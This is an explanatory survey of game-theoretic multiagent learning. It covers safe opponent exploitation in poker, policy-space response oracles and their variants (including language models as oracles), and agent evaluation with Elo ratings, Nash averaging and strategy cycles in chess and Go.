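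In a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, "forfeit", that loses to the other three, a player who starts with an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors earns 1 point if the opponent forfeits. The player can then risk losing that point to exploit the opponent. Playing rock a third of the time and paper two thirds risks an average loss of 1/3 of a point a round. If the opponent immediately switches to scissors, the best reply, the player can keep this up for three rounds and still break even on average. If the opponent keeps choosing rock, the strategy earns an average of 2/3 of a point a round, and the player can risk more in later rounds.

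Only gains from the opponent's mistakes count, not gains from lucky draws. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, no move is a mistake against an even mixture, so the rule never lets the player begin exploiting the club. For the same reason, it never lets the player begin exploiting the two Kuhn opponents who only bluff and call at the wrong rates. Profiting from them requires accepting some risk of an overall loss.

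### Looking only a few moves ahead

All of these methods assume a program can work through the whole game, or a simplified version of it. In larger games, programs search a few moves ahead and estimate what follows. Earlier methods that used this kind of search to exploit opponents assumed both players would play perfectly beyond the search limit, so they could not exploit later mistakes.

Milec and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a game of Battleships on a 2 × 2 board, where each player hides a ship that covers one square. The opponent always shoots at the top-left corner last, so a player who moves first and hides a ship there is certain to win. An older method scored only 0.25, the value of the game, when it looked one or two opponent moves ahead. It found the winning placement, which scores 1, only when it looked three moves ahead.

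Their method gives each player a short list of strategies for the rest of the game once the search reaches its limit. In the part of the search where the opponent follows the model, the model replaces the opponent's list. The method estimates the results by playing out sample games, and the player can still choose *p* to limit the risk. The method won the small Battleships game at every search depth.

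In Leduc, Milec and colleagues tested the method with *p* set to 1, where safety doesn't matter. Against an opponent who checks or folds in the first round and then bets or calls in the second, it earned 2.3 chips per hand, while the older method earned 1. The gap was much smaller against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, whose mistakes occur throughout the game. There the method earned 2.54 and the older one 2.48. However, with a list of only two strategies for the player, the method could not produce an unexploitable strategy in Leduc at any value of *p*.

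### Learning to recognise weak opponents

Milec and colleagues take the opponent model as given. AlphaExploitem, a neural network that Murgoci and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, has to infer the opponent's habits during a match. It extends AlphaHoldem, a 2022 program that learned poker by playing against its strongest past versions. AlphaExploitem adds a transformer, a type of network that processes sequences, which takes as input all the earlier hands against the current opponent. Murgoci and colleagues also trained it against hand-coded weak players and older versions of the program.

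They tested the program in Leduc against the eight weak players it had trained on and twelve it had not met. The results are in chips per hand, and the bottom row averages the best response to each opponent separately:

| Player | Eight training opponents | Twelve new opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| AlphaExploitem without the earlier hands | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 |
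| Best response to each opponent | 1.53 | 1.92 |

When Murgoci and colleagues hid the record of earlier hands, the program's winnings fell by about half, to roughly the level of equilibrium play. So most of its advantage came from recognising how the opponent played. It did not require having trained against that opponent, although the new opponents were variations on similar styles. In Kuhn poker, the advantage carried over less well to new opponents. The program earned 0.38 against its training opponents and 0.10 against new ones, compared with 0.08 and 0.04 for equilibrium play.

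AlphaExploitem also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy in Leduc. This is only weak evidence that it is hard to exploit, because an equilibrium strategy isn't designed to exploit its opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper breaks even against the equilibrium strategy but loses every round to scissors. Murgoci and colleagues did not report how much a best response would win from AlphaExploitem, and nearly all of their weak opponents played the same way throughout a match.

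### Checking the strategy before playing it

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) makes safety depend on the strategy a program is about to play, regardless of how good its opponent model is. The method starts with equilibrium play and counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations. It treats a frequency as a real deviation only when a confidence interval puts it more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. The opponent model then includes only the smallest deviation consistent with the data.

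At set points in the match, the program computes restricted responses for different values of *p*. It calculates exactly how much the best counter-strategy could win against each one, and plays a response only if that amount is within a fixed limit. A mistaken model of the opponent can therefore make the program miss profits but can't raise its expected loss above the limit, even if the opponent knows the program's strategy.

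Li and Huang tested the method in Leduc against 24 flawed opponents, with ten matches of 800 hands against each and a budget of 0.15 chips per hand:

| Method | Average gain in the last fifth of the match | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true opponent | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model half the time, otherwise equilibrium | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
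| **Li and Huang's method** | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with *p* fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| Equilibrium until winnings confirm a weakness, then best response | 0.034 | 11 | not limited |

Mixing in a best response half the time earned slightly more than the new method but was over 13 times as exploitable. A best response can be extreme even when the opponent plays almost perfectly. If a club played rock 34 per cent of the time and the other moves 33 per cent each, the best response would be to always play paper, with a gain of 0.01 and an exploitability of 1. Fixing *p* at 0.5 worked nearly as well as the new method and stayed within the budget, but had no guarantee of doing so. With *p* fixed at 0.7, exploitability rose to 0.248 on a smaller set of opponents.

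The budget mattered most against opponents that adapted to exploit the program. One test opponent computed an exact best response every time the program changed its strategy. With the budget, the program's worst expected loss in any hand was 0.063 chips, while the same program without a budget lost 1.79 chips per hand on average. Another opponent played badly at first to lure the program away from equilibrium, then exploited the deviation. Against this opponent, the program lost 0.009 chips per hand with the budget and 1.25 without it.

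The method is slow to detect small deviations spread over many situations. It began to exploit only 1 of 12 such opponents within 800 hands, 5 within 2,400 and 7 within 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, it began to exploit 0, 1 and 4. The method also needs an exact calculation of the worst case, which took about 3 milliseconds in Leduc but requires going through the entire game. Li and Huang therefore tested it only on small games, and it cannot handle full-size Texas hold'em without further approximations.

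## Policy-space response oracles: training by repeated best response

The poker programs that exploit an opponent start from a model of how that opponent plays. A program can also create its own opponents by repeatedly training a best response to the strategies it already has and adding the result to the collection. The simplest version responds only to the latest strategy, and in rock-paper-scissors it never settles on a strategy. If it starts with rock, it learns paper, then scissors, then rock again, and so on. After 300 steps it is back at rock and as exploitable as when it began, even though each new strategy beat the previous one by a full point a round and so seemed like an improvement.

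### Fictitious play and double oracle

In fictitious play, which George Brown published in 1951, each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves. Suppose both players begin with rock and, when two moves tie for best, switch away from the one they just played. After one rock, the best response is paper. After one rock and one paper, paper earns 0.5 on average while scissors earns 0 and rock −0.5, so both players choose paper again. After one rock and two papers, paper and scissors tie, so both players switch to scissors. From then on, they play each move three times in a row.

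In this run, the best response to the average of the first *n* moves always earns exactly 1/*n*. After 99 moves, each player has chosen rock 34 times, paper 32 times and scissors 33 times, so the average has an exploitability of 1/99. The average approaches the equilibrium but never reaches it. The latest move still cycles, and an opponent who knows the rule can beat it every time, so a player who wants safety must play the average instead.

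Double oracle, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, uses the payoffs as well as the history. It keeps a short list of strategies for each player and finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to those lists. An "oracle" then finds each player's best response to that equilibrium among all strategies in the full game, and the method adds it to that player's list. In rock-paper-scissors, if the lists contain only rock, the equilibrium is rock and the best response is paper. With rock and paper, both players choose paper in equilibrium, and the best response is scissors. With all three moves, the equilibrium is an even mixture. No strategy earns more than 0 against it, so the method stops with an exact equilibrium of the full game.

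| Step | Respond to latest strategy | Fictitious play | Double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Rock | Rock | Rock |
| 1 | Paper | Paper | Paper |
| 2 | Scissors | Paper | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock | Scissors | Stops at one third each |
| 4 | Paper | Scissors | |
| 5 | Scissors | Scissors | |
| 6 | Rock | Rock | |

Double oracle had to list the whole game here because the equilibrium uses all three moves. It would never add a fourth move, "forfeit", that lost to the others. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, explain why the method must stop. A finite game has finitely many pure strategies, and every round except the last adds a new one for at least one player. In the last round, both best responses are already on the lists, so neither player can gain by changing, and the current mixtures are an equilibrium of the whole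 game.

### How policy-space response oracles work

Poker and video games have far too many strategies for an exact search. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, kept the outline of double oracle but used reinforcement learning to find approximate best responses. They called the method policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. It starts with one policy per player, which moves at random, and repeats four steps:

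1. Play the existing policies against each other many times and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Compute a meta-strategy from the table, which gives each player a probability for each of their policies.
3. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn from the other players' meta-strategies. The opponents do not change during this step, so the learner faces an ordinary single-player problem.
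4. Add the new policies to the population, simulate the missing entries in the table and go back to step 2.

The table describes an empirical game, a small game whose payoffs come from simulation. Researchers had already used empirical games to study automated auctions and competitions between trading programs, but mostly with strategies that people had written, whereas PSRO also produces the strategies.

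If the first policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, these steps rebuild the three-program cycle from the rock-paper-scissors metagame. The best response to the first policy is always playing paper. The equilibrium of the two-policy table puts all the weight on paper, so the oracle returns a policy that always plays scissors. The equilibrium of the three-policy table plays each move a third of the time. No new policy can earn more than 0 against that, so training ends.

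### Choosing whom to train against

Step 2 allows any rule for setting the weights, and several older methods are special cases of PSRO. Suppose the opponent's population has *K* finished policies, plus one that is still in training:

| Weights on the *K* finished policies and the learner | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, …, 1, 0), all on the latest finished policy | Repeated best response to the latest strategy |
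| (0, 0, …, 0, 1), all on the policy still in training | Independent reinforcement learning, or self-play if both players share one policy |
| (1/*K*, 1/*K*, …, 1/*K*, 0), equal on all finished policies | Fictitious play |
| An equilibrium of the payoff table | Double oracle |

The weighting rule can change the next policy added. If the population consists of rock and paper, fictitious play weights them equally and adds a second copy of paper, the best response to that mixture. Double oracle uses the equilibrium of the game restricted to rock and paper, which puts all the weight on paper, so it adds scissors.

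Lanctot and colleagues saw drawbacks in both. Fictitious play ignores how good each policy is and may keep producing the same response. Double oracle trains only against policies the equilibrium uses, so the new policy does not learn how to play against the rest. As a compromise, they give every policy a probability of at least γ/(*K* + 1). With 10 finished policies, one learner and γ = 0.4, each gets at least 3.6 per cent of the training games. One of their rules, projected replicator dynamics, applies the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory to the payoff table and raises any share that falls below the minimum.

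They also built a faster version. PSRO trains one policy after another, and each may have to relearn basic skills. Deep Cognitive Hierarchies, named after the model of players in the guessing game, fixes the number of levels in advance and trains them all at the same time. The learner at each level plays against recent copies of the levels below it and estimates the meta-strategy from sampled games, so it needs no payoff table. Because the copies are slightly out of date, the result only approximates PSRO.

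### Agents that have only played each other

Lanctot and colleagues used a simulated game of laser tag to show what goes wrong when two agents learn only from each other. The agents move around a small grid and fire beams of light. Each sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. An agent earns a point by hitting its opponent twice, and the opponent then returns to a starting position without losing anything.

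The researchers trained several pairs of agents that differed only in the random numbers used, then paired agents from different runs. If *D* is the average total reward of two agents that trained together, and *O* is the average for two strangers, the loss is

(*D* − *O*) / *D*.

They call this dependence on a familiar partner joint policy correlation. The table gives the rewards and the losses they reported on three maps of increasing size:

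| Map | Independent learners: together | Strangers | Loss | Deep Cognitive Hierarchies: together | Strangers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small2 | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% | 28.2 | 26.6 | 6% |
| Small3 | 23.1 | 9.1 | 63% | 27.0 | 23.5 | 8% |
| Small4 | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% | 18.7 | 15.9 | 15% |

On the middle map, the rewards imply losses of 61 and 13 per cent instead of the reported 63 and 8, but the pattern is the same. On the largest map, independent learners paired with a stranger earned less than a third of their usual reward. Agents trained with Deep Cognitive Hierarchies did slightly worse than independent learners with their own partners on two of the maps, but earned nearly three times as much with strangers on the largest.

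The problem was worse when the agents could see less of the map, which suggests that each had learned to rely on its partner's habits. It almost disappeared in two other games on the same kind of grid. Agents paired with strangers lost less than 1 per cent when collecting apples, and about 2 per cent when both had to reach a destination. Lanctot and colleagues think these games need no coordination, so playing with a stranger makes little difference.

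Much of the improvement came from the first few levels. On the largest map, the loss was 25 per cent with three levels, 16 per cent with five and 15 per cent with ten. Mixing over all the levels helped on the two smaller maps, where using only the top policy raised the losses to 15 and 27 per cent, but on the largest map using only the top policy cut the loss to 12 per cent.

### Leduc poker: two kinds of average

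Laser tag has no known equilibrium to compare with, so Lanctot and colleagues also tested PSRO and Deep Cognitive Hierarchies in Leduc poker, where they could measure exploitability exactly. They compared both methods with neural fictitious self-play, which Johannes Heinrich and David Silver introduced in 2016. In that method, each player has two neural networks. The first learns to respond to the opponent. The second learns to imitate the first network's moves over the whole course of training, so it approximates the player's average strategy, which fictitious play needs.

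The exploitability of PSRO and Deep Cognitive Hierarchies fell faster at first than that of neural fictitious self-play, but levelled off at a higher value. Both earned more than neural fictitious self-play against three fixed opponents: a player who moved at random, a strategy computed with 500 passes of counterfactual regret minimization, and a version of that strategy that always took its most likely action.

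Lanctot and colleagues think the difference in exploitability comes from where each method randomises. Suppose an equilibrium requires a player to bluff with a jack a third of the time and call with a queen half of the time. A single network can learn these two probabilities separately. PSRO draws one policy for the whole hand. If its policies are deterministic, it needs three to get both probabilities right. One bluffs and calls, and the player uses it a third of the time. Another only calls, with probability one sixth, and the last does neither, with probability one half. Every further probability generally requires another policy, and poker has many decision points.

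The same training may explain the extra winnings. Each new policy learns to win as much as possible from a mixture that still includes weak policies, so it practices exploiting mistakes. Its network also has a short memory, which may let it react to an opponent's play during a hand. Lanctot and colleagues compared the result to the restricted Nash responses that Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling had developed for poker. These explanations are their interpretation, and they did not test them separately.

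*Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) points out that PSRO stores more strategies the longer it trains, while neural fictitious self-play does not.

### What the guarantee covers

PSRO has double oracle's convergence guarantee only if every best response is exact, the meta-strategy is an equilibrium of the payoff table, and the game is two-player and zero-sum. Reinforcement learning rarely finds an exact best response, so in large games the guarantee is mainly theoretical.

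Even when the guarantee holds, training can take an extremely long time. Zhang and Sandholm show this with a game in which two players each name a number. The player with the higher number scores 1 point, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. A player who names the highest number allowed can't lose, so both players name it in equilibrium. But if double oracle starts with 0, the best response is 1, because it earns 2 points while every higher number earns 1. The best response to 1 is 2, and so on, so the method adds every number in turn. If the players choose their numbers as strings of 20 binary digits, there are more than a million numbers to add, although the game can be described with only a few dozen states.

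Zhang and Sandholm note, however, that in real games tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough for strong play, even when the game is too large to enumerate. Their examples include Barrage Stratego, a shorter version of the board game Stratego.

With more players, or when the players' interests partly coincide, an equilibrium of the payoff table becomes hard to compute, and there may be several. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) replaced the equilibrium with alpha-Rank, a ranking that always gives a single answer. Alpha-Rank draws an arrow from one combination of strategies to another whenever a single player would gain by switching. It then follows the arrows at random, with a small chance of going backwards, and weights each combination by how often it comes up in the long run.

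Changing the meta-strategy without changing the oracle can prevent the method from finding the equilibrium. Muller and colleagues constructed a zero-sum game in which four strategies, A, B, C and D, beat each other in cycles by large margins, while a fifth, X, beats each of them by a tiny amount. X is the equilibrium strategy. If training starts with C, the best response is D, then A, then B. Alpha-Rank then spreads its weight over all four, and the best response is C again, because it beats B by so much. C is already in the population, so training stops without finding X. Double oracle would have continued, because X beats any mixture of the other four.

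Muller and colleagues solved this by changing the oracle's objective. Their oracle chooses the strategy that beats the largest share of the population, regardless of the size of the wins. X beats every strategy in the population, so it comes first. In two-player poker, PSRO with alpha-Rank performed about as well as the version that uses an exact equilibrium. In some games with three to five players, it converged faster than versions that use approximate equilibria.

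Other researchers have used correlated equilibria, in which the players act on a shared signal. At a crossing, for example, a traffic light determines which of two drivers goes, and neither gains by ignoring it. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no player can gain on average by deciding in advance to ignore the signal and always play the same strategy. This weaker kind of equilibrium is much easier to compute, and variants such as Joint PSRO use it to choose the meta-strategy for games that are not zero-sum. A coarse correlated equilibrium describes what the players do together, so it doesn't give one player a safe strategy to use against strangers.

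### The cost of the payoff table

The payoff table grows quickly. With 100 policies for each of two players, it has 10,000 entries, and with four players it has 100 million. Each entry may require many simulated games, and each policy is usually a separate neural network that the computer must store.

Sharma, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) removed both the table and the separate networks in *Generative Evolutionary Meta-Solver (GEMS)*. GEMS stores a short code for each policy and a single "generator" network that turns codes into policies. It estimates how well each policy does against the current mixture by playing sampled games, then gives more weight to those that do better than average. To expand the population, it varies successful codes, tests the variations against the mixture and keeps one with high estimated winnings, allowing for uncertainty. It then trains the generator on the selected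 codes, penalising large changes so that the network can still produce its earlier policies.

Sharma and colleagues compared GEMS with PSRO in a game of tag in which three pursuers chase a faster opponent. GEMS ran about six times as fast, and its memory use stayed at about 1,250 megabytes while PSRO's grew to more than 2,350. In Kuhn poker, GEMS reached an exploitability of 0.18 after 40 rounds, and the next-best method reached 0.44. Both figures are high for such a small game. Choosing every action at random gives an exploitability of about 0.46, averaged over the two seats. If Sharma and colleagues used the same scale, the competing methods had barely improved on random play, so the comparison is better evidence of GEMS's speed than of how well it finds equilibria.

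Neural population learning (NeuPL) also saves memory, by representing the population with one network that takes the meta-strategy as an input. It still needs many simulated games to estimate how well the policies do against each other.

### Which policy to add next

Early in training, PSRO's meta-strategy can be much more exploitable than another mixture of the same strategies. If the population contains only rock and paper, the equilibrium of the payoff table is to play paper every time, which loses one point a round to scissors. Playing rock a third of the time and paper two thirds would lose an average of only 1/3 of a point a round to the best counter-strategy. PSRO can't calculate this difference from the table because the table has no entry for scissors.

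A natural measure of the population itself is its population exploitability, the lowest exploitability of any mixture of its policies:

PE(Π) = min over mixtures σ of Π of exploitability(σ).

In rock-paper-scissors, the least exploitable mixture of a population's strategies has an exploitability of 1 if the population contains only rock, and 1/3 if it contains rock and paper. Adding a second copy of paper leaves this at 1/3, and adding scissors reduces it to 0. One variant, Anytime PSRO, uses the least exploitable mixture as its meta-strategy, which requires estimating how well opponents outside the population would do against the population's mixtures.

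Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, proved that for any method relying only on the payoff table, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. In some of these games, choosing different opponents to train against would reach an equilibrium in a few rounds.

Global PSRO trains several candidate policies in each round. One responds to the usual meta-strategy, and the others respond to random mixtures of the population. It then estimates the population exploitability that would result from adding each candidate and keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate. It also adds the response that did best against the new population during this test. To save computing time, one network represents all the candidates and another represents all the test responses.

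Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 13-card Goofspiel, in which players secretly bid cards from their hands to win prize cards. All the methods trained for the same 153.6 million steps, and the results are averages of four runs:

| Method | Population exploitability |
|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.046 |
| NeuPL with alpha-Rank | 0.132 |
| Diversity objective with equal weights | 0.149 |
| PSRO with alpha-Rank | 0.178 |
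| Anytime PSRO | 0.191 |
| PSRO with an equilibrium of the table | 0.193 |
| PSRO with projected replicator dynamics | 0.366 |

The diversity objective comes from an older approach that rewards a new policy both for winning and for playing differently from the existing policies. It reduced the final exploitability with three of the four rules for choosing the meta-strategy, but raised it from 0.193 to 0.211 when the meta-strategy was an equilibrium of the table. A policy can play differently without covering a weakness. Adding the same objective to Global PSRO helped most in Leduc poker and made little consistent difference elsewhere.

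Most of Global PSRO's advantage came from choosing among candidates. Picking a candidate at random, or training only the usual response, reduced the gains more than any other change Zhang and colleagues tested. In Kuhn poker, ordinary PSRO with an equilibrium of the payoff table did slightly better than Global PSRO, because a few policies already cover most of the game. They limited their method to two-player zero-sum games because population exploitability is much harder to compute in other games.

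### Language models as oracles

Reinforcement learning can be a poor oracle. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, ran PSRO with a standard reinforcement-learning oracle on 1,000-round rock-paper-scissors. They tested the result against the 43 programs from the benchmark built on Billings's tournaments. It lost an average of 109 points a match, and 423 to its worst opponent, which is far worse than random play.

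Their alternative asks a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write the best response as a Python program. The prompt contains the rules and the source code of the opponents with the most weight in the meta-strategy, or a description of them in words. A program that loses to the mixture goes back to the model for up to ten revisions. Another version uses AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model produces many variants of a program and keeps developing those that score best. Each run added 20 programs. None of the methods in the table had trained against the 43 test programs:

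| Oracle | Population return | Within-population exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with revisions | 160 | 38 |
| Language model with AlphaEvolve | 51 | 25 |
| Language model, one attempt, no information about opponents | 135 | 614 |
| Reinforcement learning | −109 | 423 |

AlphaEvolve searched hardest for a best response and produced the least exploitable mixture, but it earned only about a third as much as the version with simple revisions. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak programs lose weight in the meta-strategy as training goes on. A strong oracle therefore searches mainly for programs that don't lose to the strong ones, and rarely for programs that exploit weak opponents like many of the 43. Without information about its opponents, the model wrote programs that won many points from weak players but lost heavily to at least one of the 43.

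The best single program averaged 238 points a match, which would have put it between second and third in the original field. Like Iocaine Powder, it has many predictors (32 in its case) and favours those that have done best so far. It also tries to work out how the opponent is predicting its moves. The model's training data probably included descriptions of such programs, as Hennes and colleagues acknowledge, but the model still had to respond to a new mixture of opponents each time.

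In 100-hand matches of Leduc poker, the AlphaEvolve version won an average of 49 chips against three opponents, compared with 40 for a near-equilibrium strategy. It won 110 chips from an opponent who always calls, while the near-equilibrium strategy won 62. But it won only 42 chips from an opponent who always folds, compared with 57 for the near-equilibrium strategy, and it lost about 4 chips a match to the near-equilibrium strategy itself. Most of the programs' winnings came from estimating during the match how often the opponent folds, then betting only good hands against a caller and bluffing constantly against a folder.

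Language models can also write the rule that chooses the meta-strategy. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had AlphaEvolve start from equal weights and search for rules that gave the lowest exploitability in four small games. It found a complicated rule that mixed several ideas. The researchers then removed parts of the rule, found that some had helped only in the games used for the search, and replaced it with a simpler one.

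The simpler rule is a form of regret matching, the method counterfactual regret minimization uses to turn regrets into probabilities. It compares each policy's payoff with the unweighted average payoff of all the policies in the population instead of the payoff of the current mixture. It also spends more steps on larger populations. In tests on 18 games, the original and simplified rules both ranked in the top three every time and had the lowest exploitability in 12. Li and colleagues used exact best responses and games with fewer than 350,000 distinct situations, so it isn't clear whether the rule would help as much with the imperfect oracles that large games require.

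The same training loop works outside games if one side sets problems and the other solves them. Ke, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, had a language model write two populations of programs, one that packs items into bins as they arrive and one that generates sequences of items that are hard to pack. In each round, the model wrote a new packing program against a mixture of the generators and a new generator against a mixture of the packing programs.

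The resulting packing programs used 12.45 per cent more bins than the reference solution on a set of hard problems in which the items arrive from smallest to largest. Programs that the same search method developed on a fixed set of problems used 40.02 per cent more, the same as the simple rule of putting each item in the first bin with room. On a different task, planning the shortest route through a list of cities, Ke and colleagues also tried discarding the old programs and responding only to the latest opponent. This did better than training on a fixed set of problems but worse than keeping the whole population, especially on large and irregular maps.

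## Chess and Go: how much cycling remains among strong players

Programs that train mainly against copies of themselves play chess and Go far better than any person. This training works in both games because a strategy that beats a strong player usually beats weaker players too. It fails in rock-paper-scissors, where the learner keeps cycling through the three moves. Cycles still exist in chess and Go, and one involves a Go program that is much stronger than the best professionals.

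### A perfect strategy that nobody can compute

Chess and Go have no dice or hidden cards, and both end after a limited number of moves, so a computer could in principle find perfect play by working backwards. It would label every finished game as a win, a draw or a loss for White, then give each earlier position the label of the best move available to the player whose turn it is. Repeating this back to the opening gives the value of the game and a best move in every position. The resulting strategy needs no randomness, and because it allows for the strongest reply to each move, publishing it in advance would give opponents no advantage. Anyone who followed it and alternated colours would at least break even against every opponent.

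Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022), too many for any program people can build to play without mistakes. Different programs make different mistakes. If program A steers the game into positions that B misjudges, B does the same to C, and C does the same to A, the three beat each other in a cycle.

### Elo ratings

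Chess and Go players usually measure strength with the rating system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. According to *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), LMSYS Chatbot Arena uses it to compare language models as well. Each player has a single rating *r*, and the predicted chance that player *i* beats player *j* is

1 / (1 + 10^((*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ)/400)).

A player rated 200 points above an opponent has a predicted 76 per cent chance of winning. After each game, a player's rating changes by 16 or 32 times the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted chance of winning. With a factor of 32, the favourite in this example gains about 8 points for winning and loses about 24 for losing.

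Suppose that A always beats B, B always beats C, C always beats A, and each pair plays equally often. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues prove in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that Elo ratings settle when each player's predicted number of wins equals the actual number. Here each player wins half of its games, so all three ratings settle at the same value, and Elo predicts an even game for every pair although one player in each pair always wins.

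Now add an exact copy of C. B has gained an opponent it always beats, and A has gained one it always loses to. B's rating settles about 92 points above the average and A's about 92 below:

| Game | Actual chance | Elo prediction with A, B and C | Elo prediction with a copy of C added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 100% | 50% | 26% |
| B beats C | 100% | 50% | 63% |
| C beats A | 100% | 50% | 63% |

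B is now the clear favourite against A, who beats B every time. Nobody's play has changed.

Balduzzi and colleagues found a real cycle in published results for AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It involves two reduced versions of AlphaGo and another Go program, Zen. One version relied on a network that estimates who is winning (the value network), and the other on a network that suggests moves (the policy network):

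| Game | Actual chance | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three games. The last column uses Balduzzi and colleagues' extension of Elo, which gives each player two extra numbers, *a* and *b*, and adds *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ − *b*ᵢ*a*ⱼ to the rating difference. This term can favour A over B, B over C and C over A. However, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that adding copies of a player can still distort these ratings.

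*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that Elo can also rank players in the wrong order when there is no cycle. Suppose one player beats each of two others 55 per cent of the time, and the second player beats the third 95 per cent of the time. If each pair plays once, the first player wins 1.10 games on average and the second wins 1.40. Elo therefore ranks the second player higher, although the first is the favourite against both of the others.

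### Nash averaging

To remove the effect of copies, Balduzzi and colleagues rate each agent against an equilibrium mixture of the agents instead of the average opponent. They set up a metagame in which two players each choose a mixture of agents. The payoff is the average log-odds that one player's agent beats the other's, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). An even game has log-odds of 0, and a 99 per cent chance of winning has log-odds of 4.6. If the metagame has several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. The rating of agent *i*, called its Nash average, is

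*n*ᵢ = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ *p*\*ⱼ,

where *A*ᵢⱼ is the log-odds that *i* beats *j* and *p*\*ⱼ is the equilibrium weight of agent *j*.

Take the same cycle, but with each winner succeeding 99 per cent of the time. The equilibrium gives A, B and C a third each, and all three ratings are 0. After a second copy of C joins, the equilibrium gives A and B a third each and the two copies a sixth each. A's rating is then

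4.6 × 1/3 − 4.6 × 1/6 − 4.6 × 1/6 = 0,

and the others are still 0 as well. A copy gets the same results as the original against every opponent, so the equilibrium only divides C's share between them. Adding weak agents doesn't inflate anyone's rating either, because the equilibrium gives them no weight.

If one agent is the favourite against all the others, Nash averaging gives it all the weight, and every other agent's rating is its log-odds of beating that one. A small change in the data can therefore change a rating abruptly. In one example from Balduzzi and colleagues, three agents form a cycle, but one has a slight overall advantage. All three ratings stay at 0 as this advantage grows, until it passes a threshold and one agent's rating drops to −1.5, meaning an 18 per cent chance of beating the leader. The ratings also depend on which agents are in the table, so a program looks unbeatable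 if the table includes no opponent that exploits it.

### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the strategies in games people enjoy playing form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents transitive strength, so higher strategies generally beat lower ones. Width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat each other in cycles. The shape is widest in the middle, where players have many styles, each with its own weaknesses. It narrows towards the upper end because results among strong players depend mostly on skill, and towards the lower end because few strategies lose to everyone.

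Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle is extremely wide in many games. Their proof concerns "*n*-bit communicative" games, in which each player can send the other *n* bits of information through their moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. In such a game, for any pattern of wins and losses among 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down), there are strategies that produce that pattern.

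One can construct a cycle of strategies by giving each one a number and the same table of who should beat whom. Each strategy first spells out its number in its moves and reads its opponent's number from the opponent's moves. Both then look up the result in the table and play to produce it. The strategies form a cycle if, in the table, each beats the one before it and the first beats the last.

In tic-tac-toe, each player can send the other 5.58 bits through their moves before the game is decided, enough for a cycle of 47 strategies. Rock-paper-scissors allows none, because the only move decides the game. In Go, each player can fill half of the board, or 180 points, in any order without capturing anything. There are 180! possible orders, enough to send more than 1,000 bits, and either player can still resign afterwards. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

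The strategies in these cycles are weak, because they spend the opening sending a code and then lose on purpose whenever the table requires it. The theorem shows that cycles are plentiful among mediocre strategies, but not that they become rare among strong ones. Tic-tac-toe provides some evidence that they do. Czarnecki and colleagues calculated the cycle length that the theorem guarantees among players who search a fixed number of moves ahead, and it fell rapidly as the players searched further.

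### Nash clustering

Czarnecki and colleagues measure the shape of a game by sorting its strategies into clusters, a method called Nash clustering. They find an equilibrium of the payoff table and put every strategy it uses into the first cluster. They then remove those strategies, find an equilibrium of what remains, and repeat until no strategies are left. A cluster's place in the order measures its strength, and its size measures how much cycling there is at that level.

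For example, suppose a game has rock, paper and scissors, a "master" move that beats all three, and a "forfeit" that loses to everything. The first cluster is the master move, the second is rock, paper and scissors, and the third is the forfeit, so the sizes are 1, 3 and 1. In general, an earlier cluster as a whole never does worse than a later one, but a single strategy can lose to one from a later cluster.

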